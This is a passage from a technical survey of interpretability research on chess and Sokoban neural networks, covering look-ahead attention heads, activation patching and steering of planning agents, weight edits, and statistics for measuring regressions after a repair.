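As a side effect, filtering the puzzles raised the share in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move from 47% to 83%. The two moves usually share a square because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. All the effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles where the moves land on different squares, and there the single link in L12H12 matters less than the head's other 4,095 weights combined.

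Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere, as in the g6 puzzle, and its effect is larger when the line ends in mate. When the three moves land on three different squares, no single head has a strong effect. In some longer lines, another head in the same layer, L12H17, carries much of the information back, mainly when there is no mate. Strengthening L12H12 to correct missed sacrifices would therefore probably affect mating attacks more than sacrifices that win material.

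Cruz also found that patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move (the solver's fourth), he used 2,200 longer puzzles and found a small effect in most types. A probe predicted that move's landing square only slightly better than it did on a random network. The evidence therefore extends to roughly seven moves, where the network's look-ahead is much less reliable than at three.

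The results for the opponent's moves are harder to interpret. Probes predict these moves accurately, but patching their landing squares has little effect when none of the solver's moves shares the square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse.

To test whether the network represents more than one line, Cruz searched four million puzzles for positions where it gives two first moves at least 30% probability each and predicts how both lines continue with high confidence. About 600 met all his conditions. Patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is good evidence that both lines affect the output, but it does not show that the network compares them, because move probabilities sum to one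 and lowering one candidate's score therefore raises the other's probability. L12H12 also seemed to handle the two lines independently.

Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead along a single line of moves, and they do not have a full account of how it does so. Passing information back from a future move is not a complete search like the one Leela runs outside the network.

### Calculation or a memorised pattern

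Pattern matching could also explain these results. Leela may have learned many patterns that span several moves, such as "sacrifice on g6 if the pawn must recapture and a rook can reach the h-file". Such a pattern also has to include the rook's landing square, so damaging the activations there would break it. Cruz says he cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

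One of his findings favours a more general mechanism. L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or three to five. Separate memorised patterns for each case would not explain this very well. But he also composed some positions in which two different sacrifices each force mate, which he could not find in the Lichess puzzles, and the network sometimes chose neither, even in fairly simple examples. A general procedure for calculating two moves ahead should handle unfamiliar positions better.

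Correcting a computation shared across many positions could fix many missed sacrifices, while correcting one of thousands of separate patterns might leave the rest unchanged. The attention heads that Jenner and colleagues found are used in many puzzles, but the patterns that feed into them might still be separate.

### Tracing a missed mate in one

Jenner and Cruz mostly started from moves on the board and looked for where the network represents them. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead decomposed the computations of BT4, a newer Leela network, without choosing the concepts in advance.

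Each layer of the network has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained a simpler substitute to imitate each part. For an MLP with input $\mathbf{x}$, the substitute computes

$$\mathbf{z}=\operatorname{TopK}(W_E\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_E),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}=W_D\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_D$$

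The vector $\mathbf{z}$ has 16,384 entries, called *features*, and the TopK operation sets all but the 30 largest to zero. The output $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is then a sum of at most 30 vectors and a constant, which is much easier to examine than the original computation. The substitute for the attention part works similarly, but its features collect information from other squares.

Lin and colleagues used simple chess rules to check what some features represent. One is active only on the player's own pawns. Another usually marks squares where the player's queen or rook can give check, but this rule held in only 64.5% of the cases where the feature was active. The substitutes also lose information, failing to account for up to 40% of the variance in each part's output.

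To measure a feature's influence, they subtracted its vector from the original network's activations and recorded how a move's probability changed. They kept the most influential features for each move and linked those that affect one another. For the g6 sacrifice, this recovered rook-attack features on h4 whose information later reaches g6, which agrees with the earlier results from a different method and Leela network.

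The paper's main example is a mistake by the network. White can mate in one by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for the pawn capture fxg7+. The table shows how several changes affect the probability of the mating move.

| Change | Probability of mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the link from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | 23.4% |
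| Subtract twice the contribution of those features | 0.7% |
| Copy a feature for the black rook's defence onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

Removing one feature on one square changed the network's first choice to the mating move, so the interventions affected more than the probabilities. Cutting the bishop links had a modest effect, which fits Lin and colleagues' view that several layers carry similar information. The 0.7% is harder to interpret because subtracting twice a feature's contribution reverses it instead of removing it.

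They think the network makes the mistake because the g2 pawn leads it to overestimate how much its position depends on defence. With the pawn there, it represents the queen as protected and White's king as stable, which favours a cautious continuation. They tested parts of this explanation. Removing the pawn feature reduced a feature for queen exchanges by 37% and added 62 percentage points to the mating move, but suppressing the exchange feature itself added only 3.6. Most of the pawn's influence must come through something other than the exchange feature, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

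Removing the pawn feature identified an input that the mistake depends on, but it isn't a repair either. The pawn really is on g2, and an engine that ignored its own pawns would play terribly. Someone would still have to find the faulty computation that uses this input. With tree search on, there may be nothing to repair, since the search would soon find the checkmate.

A broader measurement is more encouraging for targeted edits. They took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves and calculated the number shared as a fraction of all the features in either set. The overlap averaged 7%, and 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. Changing the features for a bad move might therefore have little effect on the other top move in that position. But this compares only moves in the same position, and the same features may support good moves in other positions.

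### When the important layers move

A well-tested mechanism may still be less important under other conditions. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, shows this in Maia-3, a network that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves. Maia-3 takes an Elo rating as an input, so a user can ask for a beginner's move or a strong player's move without changing any weights.

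Litman ablated each of the network's 128 attention heads at ratings from 700 to 2500 and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. He summarised the result as an average depth,

$$D=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes from heads in layer $\ell$. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose, in a network with only eight layers. For similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved by 0.52 to 0.55. These figures come from positions where the network chose the attacking move at every rating, so the same decision came to depend on different layers.

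Greater confidence in good moves does not explain the shift, because the computation behind the network's most probable blunders also moved deeper as the rating rose, even though those blunders became less likely. A second method, which checks how early a move's score approaches its final value, gave a similar result.

The early head that mattered most at low ratings contributed about the same amount across ratings. Two later heads became four to eight times more influential as the rating rose, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks. An engineer who studied the network at a rating of 700 and edited only the early head would miss much of what produces the same move at 2500.

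Leela has no rating input, and Litman's main results come from one model of 23 million weights. Still, correcting an agent by retraining it also changes the conditions under which a mechanism was first found. Jenner and colleagues had to fine-tune Leela to work without the history of earlier positions, and some heads they had already interpreted seemed to do the same job afterwards, though they call this anecdotal. In a separately trained network, there is no particular reason to expect the twelfth head in layer 12 to do what L12H12 does in Leela.

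### Using the results on a missed sacrifice

Suppose Leela's network fails to play a sound mating sacrifice. Because the network's own move is different, an engineer could enter the sacrifice's landing square into the probe by hand and check whether the probe predicts the mating square. If it doesn't, the network may never have computed the follow-up, and it probably needs more training. If the probe predicts the square but L12H12 passes little information back, that link is a plausible target for correction. If both look normal, the fault is probably in a later layer or another head.

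These rules have not been tested as a way to diagnose errors. Jenner and colleagues fitted the probe only to puzzles that Leela solves, so on other puzzles it might fail because of its own limitations rather than Leela's.

Improving the mechanism is also harder than breaking it. Jenner and colleagues designed all their look-ahead ablations to make the right move less likely. An engineer could instead increase the weight between the two relevant squares, but would already need to know the combination. A lasting repair would have to strengthen the head in general, perhaps by training only its weights on positions where Leela missed a sacrifice. None of these studies tried this, and nobody knows whether weak links of this kind cause many of Leela's mistakes.

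The danger is that the network would also start to play unsound sacrifices. The altered positions from the patching experiments would be a good test for this. Each closely resembles a puzzle with a winning first move, but has a small change that made Leela reject that move. If an engine confirms that the move fails in the altered position, a repaired network should still reject it.

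## Reading, changing and reverse-engineering plans in Sokoban agents

In chess, researchers have found parts of a look-ahead computation, but nobody has worked out how the weights produce a whole plan. They have come much closer in Sokoban. The board is small, the network has only 1.29 million weights, and there is no opponent, so a plan is a route for each box and one for the agent. Researchers have read such plans from DRC agents, whose networks keep a small memory for every square, and have changed those plans during play. They have also traced part of how the weights build them.

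### Behaviour that suggests planning

Guez and colleagues had only their agent's behaviour as evidence of planning. Many definitions of planning require an explicit model of the environment, which their agent lacks. They object that such definitions might exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and they propose judging by behaviour instead. They expect an agent that plans to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time to compute.

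Solving new levels is weak evidence that an agent plans. On the easiest levels, DRC(3,3) solved 99% and a ResNet, a standard architecture for recognising images, solved 96%, while a network whose design copies a planning algorithm solved only 56%.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and gave it extra thinking steps by making it stand still at the start of each level. Six thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7 percentage points, although the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Without thinking steps, the agent tended to push its first box onto a target about four steps too early in levels where doing so can make the rest of the puzzle unsolvable.

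The agent also gains time to plan by walking in circles before it commits to a push. Its internal plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained an agent with a small bonus for standing still, it spent more of this time standing still, but the total number of steps in such cycles stayed the same. The agent apparently needs the extra time rather than the movement. Training it not to circle could therefore make it worse, even though the circling may look like an error.

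Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built levels that suggest what the agent uses the time for. One box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The agent starts beside the near box. If it pushes that box straight onto the near target, it collects a small reward but permanently blocks the corridor.

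They made 80 of these levels for each of four corridor lengths. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to reach half with 10 squares, and three with 14. One would expect this if information about the far box has to travel back along the corridor before it can affect the first move.

### Reading the plan one square at a time

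To read the plan directly, Bush and colleagues defined two concepts that apply to a single square. *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never, where "never" means the event won't happen again in the episode. These values depend on what the agent does later, so squares can only be labelled after the episode ends.

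For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe, which they call a 1x1 probe, on only the 32 activations at a given square. It has 160 weights, 32 for each of the concept's five possible values. A probe this small can hardly compute a route by itself. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the square.

Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. The probes were therefore scored by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all five values, which gives rare directions as much weight as "never". A probe gets a high F1 score for "left", for example, only if it finds most of the "left" squares and is usually right when it predicts "left".

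The probes on the agent's activations did far better than the baseline at every layer. For squares with the value "up", one baseline probe had an F1 of 0, while the corresponding probe on the third layer had 0.84. A 1x1 baseline is easy to beat, because the contents of one square are almost no help in predicting where a box will go. Giving the baseline the surrounding 3x3 patch improved it considerably, but it still did far worse than the probes on the activations. The same patch barely improved those probes, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square.

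Together, the predictions for all the squares form arrows on the board, and Bush and colleagues watched these arrows change as the network computed. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once, until they met. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target, but the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind it for the last pushes. Within a few updates, the network replaced this route with a longer one that works.

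These observations are qualitative, and most come from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. But a measurement across 1,000 episodes supports them. During five thinking steps, which give the network 15 extra updates, the decoded plan became a steadily better prediction of what the agent then did.

Whether this amounts to search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. In their 2024 paper, they could not find such a value for each plan, and the benefit of thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to explore. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense. Their later study of the agent's weights found something that partly functions as such a value.

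### Steering the agent onto a worse route

If the agent uses these representations, changing them should change its route. The probe for each value $k$ has a vector of weights $\mathbf{w}_k$, and Bush and colleagues added it to the activations $\mathbf{g}$ at a chosen square:

$$\mathbf{g}'_{x,y}=\mathbf{g}_{x,y}+\mathbf{w}_k$$

Each test level was designed with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In some levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in others they were for a box. The intervention added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. It also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

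Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The table gives the average success rates for five trained probes and for vectors of similar length from five random probes.

| Layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

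For the agent's route at layer 3, random vectors had a surprisingly high average success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across five random probes. With that average and spread, at least one probe must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can drive the agent off it. Comparing the trained vectors with a single random one might therefore have led to the wrong conclusion. The result for box routes at layer 3 is clearer, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

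Success also depends on the strength of the vector. Bush and colleagues found that a weak vector has little effect and a very strong one produces activations outside the network's normal range, so both succeed less often. Editing more squares of the long route helped at low strength and hurt at high strength. When they added only the direction vectors and did not edit the short route, success fell, much more for the agent's path than for the box's. Much of the original success therefore came from discouraging the route that the agent prefers.

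The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues contains a harsher test, with edits at arbitrary moments of ordinary hard levels. For a probe with weights $\mathbf{p}$, they changed the activations $\mathbf{h}$ to

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\frac{\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2}\max\left(0,\;\alpha-\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{p}\right)$$

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the chosen direction to $\alpha$, and it does nothing if the score is already that high. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

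The box then moved in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases. The agent often did not follow an edit that would have left a box stuck, such as against a wall it would later need to leave. To allow for this, the test was repeated with all three alternative directions, counting a success if any of them worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when any of the three directions counted. The boxes' routes probably determine the agent's route most of the time, so editing the agent's route alone contradicts the rest of the plan.

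The agent's behavior after the edits is at least as relevant to repair. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a worse plan on the agent, in most cases it formed a better one and followed it. The edit had changed the plan but not the process that makes plans.

### Solving levels that the agent normally fails

Steering a good agent onto a bad route shows that a plan matters, but a repair has to steer an agent from a bad route onto a good one. Bush and colleagues tried this on 200 levels with the blocked-corridor trap, again made from 25 designs. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps but solved the vast majority when given enough steps, so it could work out the answer but acted too soon.

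They tried to supply the missing part of the plan by hand, in three ways. One edit marked the target at the mouth of the corridor as a square the agent would step onto on its way in. Another marked the near box to be pushed out of the way, and the third did both. They repeated each edit at every internal update until the agent moved the near box, and counted the attempt as a success if the agent then solved the whole level.

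The edits worked, but their success rates depended on the layer. In layer 2, marking the agent's path into the corridor was highly successful, while marking the push was no better than adding random vectors. In layer 3, marking the push worked much better than marking the path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between routes in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, and that layer 3 still updates the boxes' routes but no longer checks for these conflicts.

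The edit to the agent's path is the more interesting of the two because it doesn't specify what to do with the near box. It effectively gives the network the information that the agent will need to walk through this square. The network still had to compute that a box there would be in the way, and it evidently did. The rest of its planning was sound, but it lacked a conclusion that it would have reached a few updates later. Of the five causes of a bad move, this is an example of too few internal planning steps.

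This intervention corrects real failures by changing a plan representation, but only in the levels where somebody applies it. That person has to know which square is the mouth of the corridor and which way to push the box, which is most of the solution. The weights stay the same, so the agent makes the same mistake in the next level.

A rule that marks every target at the mouth of a corridor could automate the edit. In levels where the corridor leads nowhere useful, the rule might stop the agent from pushing a box onto that target when it should. Bush and colleagues did not test the edits on such levels. Thinking steps fix most of the same failures and don't require anyone to look for corridors.

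### How the weights build a plan

Correcting the agent in every level requires knowing how it makes its plans. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*) traces the plans of the network from the 2024 paper back to its weights.

Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found 20 that represent pushes of a box in one direction (box-right, for example), 10 that represent moves of the agent and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 *path channels*. Of the other 37, some mark targets or hold the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

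Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore plan two pushes in different directions from the same square. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel, then transfers it to a short-term channel once the agent has made the earlier push.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels store the plan by erasing the channels' memory. At each step, they replaced the channels' activations with those that the network computes from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still respond to the current board but lost anything built up over earlier steps. On medium-difficulty levels, the solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels does not explain the difference,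 since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The 10.5% drop means that some of what the agent needs is stored outside the path channels.

They also edited the channels directly and measured how often they could change the agent's next action. The table includes the probes from the 2024 paper for comparison.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next move, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
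| Channels that hold the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The next-move channels have the highest scores but are the least useful for repair, because they are almost the network's output and editing them is much like overriding a single move. The path channels are further from the output, so editing them changes the agent's plan. Here too, the agent's own moves are harder to change, because the channels for its path matter only when it is not pushing a box, and the test included many moments when it was.

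The network computes each channel with *kernels*, 3-by-3 grids of weights that combine the activations of a square and its neighbours. It applies the same kernels at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues identified what several groups of kernels do.

The kernels that read the board start a route ahead of each box and behind each target. *Plan extension kernels* then lengthen the routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The kernels that extend a route in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn a corner, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. At walls and targets, negative contributions stop the route from extending further.

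When two routes leave the same square in different directions, their short-term channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the connections between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, two equally good routes both stayed active.

The network also uses the same extension kernels to prune dead-end routes. A route that runs into a wall gets a negative activation there, and the kernels carry it back along the route just as they carry positive ones. When the negative activation reaches the last junction, the route that was rejected earlier can replace the blocked one. The strength of a route's activations therefore works rather like an estimate of its value, which the 2024 paper had looked for but not found.

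To check the pruning mechanism, they took a 20-by-20 level in which the network first follows a dead end and then recovers. When they forced the negative activations at the wall to be positive, the network kept the dead end and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activations. Reversing the sign of those activations prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because negative activations in those channels also serve other purposes, including the competition between directions.

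Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, had the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels. The explanation therefore applies to more than one training run, though it covers only this architecture and this game.

### A route that grows and then disappears

An invented example with a much simpler rule shows how extension and pruning can come from the same weights. A box stands on square A. To its right are the empty squares B and C and then a wall. The target is somewhere below A, so the box should go down, but the network tries the right first. The activation $a_i$ of each square in the box-right channel changes by the rule

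$$a_i'=\operatorname{clip}\left(a_{i-1}+2\,a_{i+1}\right)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ belongs to the square on the left and $a_{i+1}$ to the square on the right, and the clip function keeps the result between −1 and 1. For A, the box takes the place of the left neighbour and supplies a constant 1. The wall's value is 0 until the route reaches it and −1 from then on.

| Update | A (box) | B | C | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
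| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The route grows by one square per update until it reaches the wall. The rule then carries the −1 back towards the box. For instance, at update 5, C becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1.

Now suppose that the box-down channel has a constant activation of 0.5 at A, and that the plan follows the direction with the higher activation. Up to update 6, right has an activation of 1, so the plan goes right. By update 7, right has fallen to −1, so the plan switches to down and a new route can grow towards the target. The agent would push the box into the dead end if it had to move after update 4, but not if it had a few thinking steps first.

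### Scaling the weights to solve a 40-by-40 level

Taufeeque and colleagues scaled the agent's weights because its routes fade after 10 to 15 squares, too soon to connect on large boards.

They tried this on two families of levels. In the zig-zag levels, the route winds through alleys of adjustable length. The original network solves these up to 15 by 15, and multiplying the weights by 1.2 extended this to 25 by 25. The other levels are larger versions of the dead-end level from the pruning test. The original network solves the 20 by 20 version but fails at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40, while the edited network solves versions up to 40 by 40.

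The factor of 1.4 given earlier comes from the paper's main text, but the correct factor is probably 1.2. The paper's appendix, which describes the experiment in detail, gives 1.2 and reports that at 1.4, on a 40-by-40 board, the plan gets stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere change chaotically at every step.

The margin may be so narrow because any change to the weights compounds with each square. Suppose, for illustration, that a route keeps 80% of its strength with each new square. After 10 squares, $0.8^{10}$ or about 11% is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves about 66% after 10 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows with distance. The real network limits how large activations can get, but mistaken routes would also grow to that limit, and negative activations would be less able to remove them. Even at 1.2,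 routes still fade on even larger boards.

The edit was also less selective than the explanation might suggest. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied all the weights that update the layers' hidden activations, including those of channels unrelated to routes. The diagnosis that routes were fading led to a helpful edit, but the edit worked less well when they scaled only the kernels of the channels they had labelled as path channels.

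The result is promising as a repair, but it covers only two families of hand-made levels, with a single design in the larger family. Taufeeque and colleagues give no solve rate for the edited network on ordinary 10-by-10 levels, where the original weights were already about right and stronger ones could stop the network from discarding bad routes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the edit damages the agent's normal play.

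Even the original network can't play on large boards by itself, because its output stage accepts only the 10-by-10 size. On larger boards, a probe with 135 weights replaces that stage and picks the moves. On boards where both work, the probe predicts the network's next action 77.9% of the time. The player that solved the 40-by-40 level therefore had a different output stage from the one that plays ordinary levels. A test for damage would have to reconnect the scaled weights to the original output stage, which never received activations of that size in training.

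### Correcting one plan or the rule that makes plans

The invented corridor can also show the difference between these two kinds of correction. Lowering the weight on the right-hand neighbour from 2 to 0.5 gives the network a fault. The route still grows and hits the wall, but C now settles at 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, while A and B stay at 1. The negative activation never gets back to the box, so the agent pushes the box into the dead end.

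An engineer could set the activation at A to −1 by hand, and the box-down channel would win immediately. At the next update, however, the rule would set the activation to 1 + 0.5 × 1, capped at 1, which would restore the bad plan. The engineer has to hold the edit in place until the agent has moved, as Bush and colleagues did, and repeat it in the next dead end.

Restoring the weight to 2 corrects dead ends of every length, including ones nobody has examined. But it can also cause regressions. Suppose the right route in another level goes from A to B and then turns down, so pushing right from A is correct. The straight continuation through C still hits the wall and sends −1 back to A. Unless the turn at B sends back enough positive activation to outweigh that −1, the stronger weight deletes a good route that the faulty network would have kept.

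Extra thinking time is the other correction that applies to every level, and it has been tested in ordinary play. With six thinking steps, the agent's solve rate rose from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard levels, from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium ones and from 99.3% to 99.7% on the easiest. These are only averages, but any edit to the planning weights should have to beat them, and for many failures extra thinking time may be the better repair.

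Waiting would not change which routes the agent prefers, though. The training reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so the agent should choose short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly planned routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each had two squares left to plan, the network chose the longer route, because its last stretch was straight and its activation was stronger on arrival. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first, which is usually the shortest.

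If this led to a bad route on a real board, one could change the rule by strengthening the kernels that turn corners relative to those that go straight, though nobody has tried it. According to the explanation, the change should matter in levels where a straight route competes with a winding one.

Other errors can't yet be corrected. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent's starting square by one, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes makes it switch to a different and not necessarily better plan. They also can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. To correct a bad choice of that kind, an engineer would first have to find its cause, which may lie in the 21 channels that still have no label.

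## How to measure damage to the rest of play

To measure how much a repair such as the scaled Sokoban weights has damaged the rest of play, one has to run the old and new agents on the same positions, count how many results improved and how many got worse, and know the smallest loss the test could have detected.

### Measures on three sets of positions

The *target set* contains positions with the target error. The *related set* contains positions with related errors, and whoever designs the repair must not see these positions beforehand. The *unrelated set* is a random sample of positions from the agent's ordinary play.

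Suppose that in one of these sets the old agent plays $W$ positions wrongly and $C$ correctly. The repair fixes $f$ of the $W$ and causes regressions in $r$ of the $C$. Then

$$\text{fix rate}=\frac{f}{W},\qquad \text{regression rate}=\frac{r}{C},\qquad \text{regressions per fix}=\frac{r}{f}$$

If the fix rate is high on the target set and low on the related set, the repair is little better than a list of exceptions. The regression rate matters most on the unrelated set.

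The number of regressions per fix can be very misleading, because target errors are far more common in a test than in ordinary play. Suppose a repair fixes 80 of 100 target positions and breaks 1 of 1,000 unrelated ones, a ratio of 80 fixes to one regression. If the target error occurs once in 10,000 positions of ordinary play, the repair will produce 0.8 fixes and about 10 regressions over those positions, or roughly 12 regressions per fix. Chess puzzles are also selected positions, so a ratio counted on puzzles could be quite different in ordinary games.

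The value head needs a separate measure, since it can get worse before any move changes. With $v$ and $v'$ as the old and new values and $v^*$ as the best available estimate of the true one, the change in value error over $n$ positions is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\left[\left(v'(s)-v^*(s)\right)^2-\left(v(s)-v^*(s)\right)^2\right]$$

A positive result means that the evaluations have become less accurate. Squaring the errors prevents overestimates in some positions from cancelling underestimates in others.

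The last measure is the divergence between the old and new move probabilities, $p$ and $p'$:

$$D(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{p(a\mid s)}{p'(a\mid s)}$$

The divergence $D$ is zero if the probabilities are identical. One can compute it on millions of positions without knowing the right move in any of them. But it measures change rather than harm. If the top two moves go from 40% and 35% to 35% and 40%, the agent's choice changes and $D$ is only 0.007. If they go from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, the choice stays the same and $D$ is 0.12. Divergence is therefore best for finding positions to inspect, and the largest values are more useful than the mean.

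### Why a stable average is weak evidence

Fixes and regressions can cancel in the share of correct moves, just as they can in the win rate. Suppose the old agent plays 9,000 of 10,000 unrelated positions correctly, and the repair causes 300 fixes and 300 regressions. The share stays at 90%, although the agent now misplays one in thirty of the positions it used to get right. The standard significance test for paired results uses $(f-r)/\sqrt{f+r}$, where $f$ is the number of fixes and $r$ the number of regressions. This is also zero here, so only the number of regressions shows the damage.

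Some of these regressions may have nothing to do with the repair. Almost any further training changes some moves, and an engine that searches on several processor cores may play differently from one run to the next. One can measure these unrelated changes by running the old agent twice, and by training a copy of it on random positions for as long as the repair training lasted, as Schut and colleagues did with their students.

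Outside games, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, set similar goals for a repair. It should fix a set of failures $\mathcal{F}$ and similar future cases while keeping performance elsewhere about the same. They avoid retraining from scratch, partly because the result may differ drastically from the original network and lose properties worth keeping. Their method assumes that harmful training examples caused the failures. To find those examples, they fit the network to the failures as well as the original data $\mathcal{D}$, then give each training example $z$ the score

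$$\hat r(z)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}\left[\log p(z\mid\theta)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D},\mathcal{F}}\left[\log p(z\mid\theta)\right]$$

Each term is the log probability of the example's recorded answer, averaged over plausible settings of the weights $\theta$. A high score means that learning to handle the failures made the network worse at $z$. Tanno and colleagues treat high-scoring examples as causes of the failures and remove their influence. In a game agent, many of these examples might be sound positions where the repair would worsen play, so the score could help decide which positions to test for regressions.

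### How many games a match needs

A match between the old and the new agent measures the combined effect of all the changes. If the new agent is $d$ Elo points stronger, its expected score per game (1 for a win, ½ for a draw) is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

For human players, the Elo formula for expected scores is only a model. According to *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), published by the international chess federation (FIDE), tournament results from 2010 to 2014 did not match the probabilities in FIDE's own tables. This hardly matters in a match between two engines, because the Elo difference is just the match score converted to another scale.

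Between nearly equal players, one Elo point is worth $\ln(10)/1600\approx 0.00144$ points per game. A loss of 5 Elo therefore lowers the expected score from 0.5 to about 0.4928, a difference of 0.0072. If half the games are draws and the rest split evenly, the variance of a single result is

$$\tfrac14\left(1-\tfrac12\right)^2+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)^2+\tfrac14\left(0-\tfrac12\right)^2=0.125$$

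To detect the loss with 80% probability, while raising a false alarm in only 5% of matches between equal players, one needs

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.125}{0.0072^2}\approx 19{,}000$$

independent games. The number grows with the inverse square of the loss.

| Loss in Elo | Change in expected score | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.029 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 0.0072 | 19,000 |
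| 2 | 0.0029 | 118,000 |
| 1 | 0.0014 | 474,000 |

A 400-game match has the same 80% chance of detecting a loss in strength only if the loss is at least about 35 Elo. If a paper reports "no significant change in strength" after a match of that length, the repair could still have done considerable damage.

Stockfish's developers do play this many games. In February 2026 they tuned the engine for very long thinking times, then checked how much this had weakened it at short ones. That test, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026), used 17,504 games, 48% of which were draws, and the score corresponds to a loss of 5.6 Elo.

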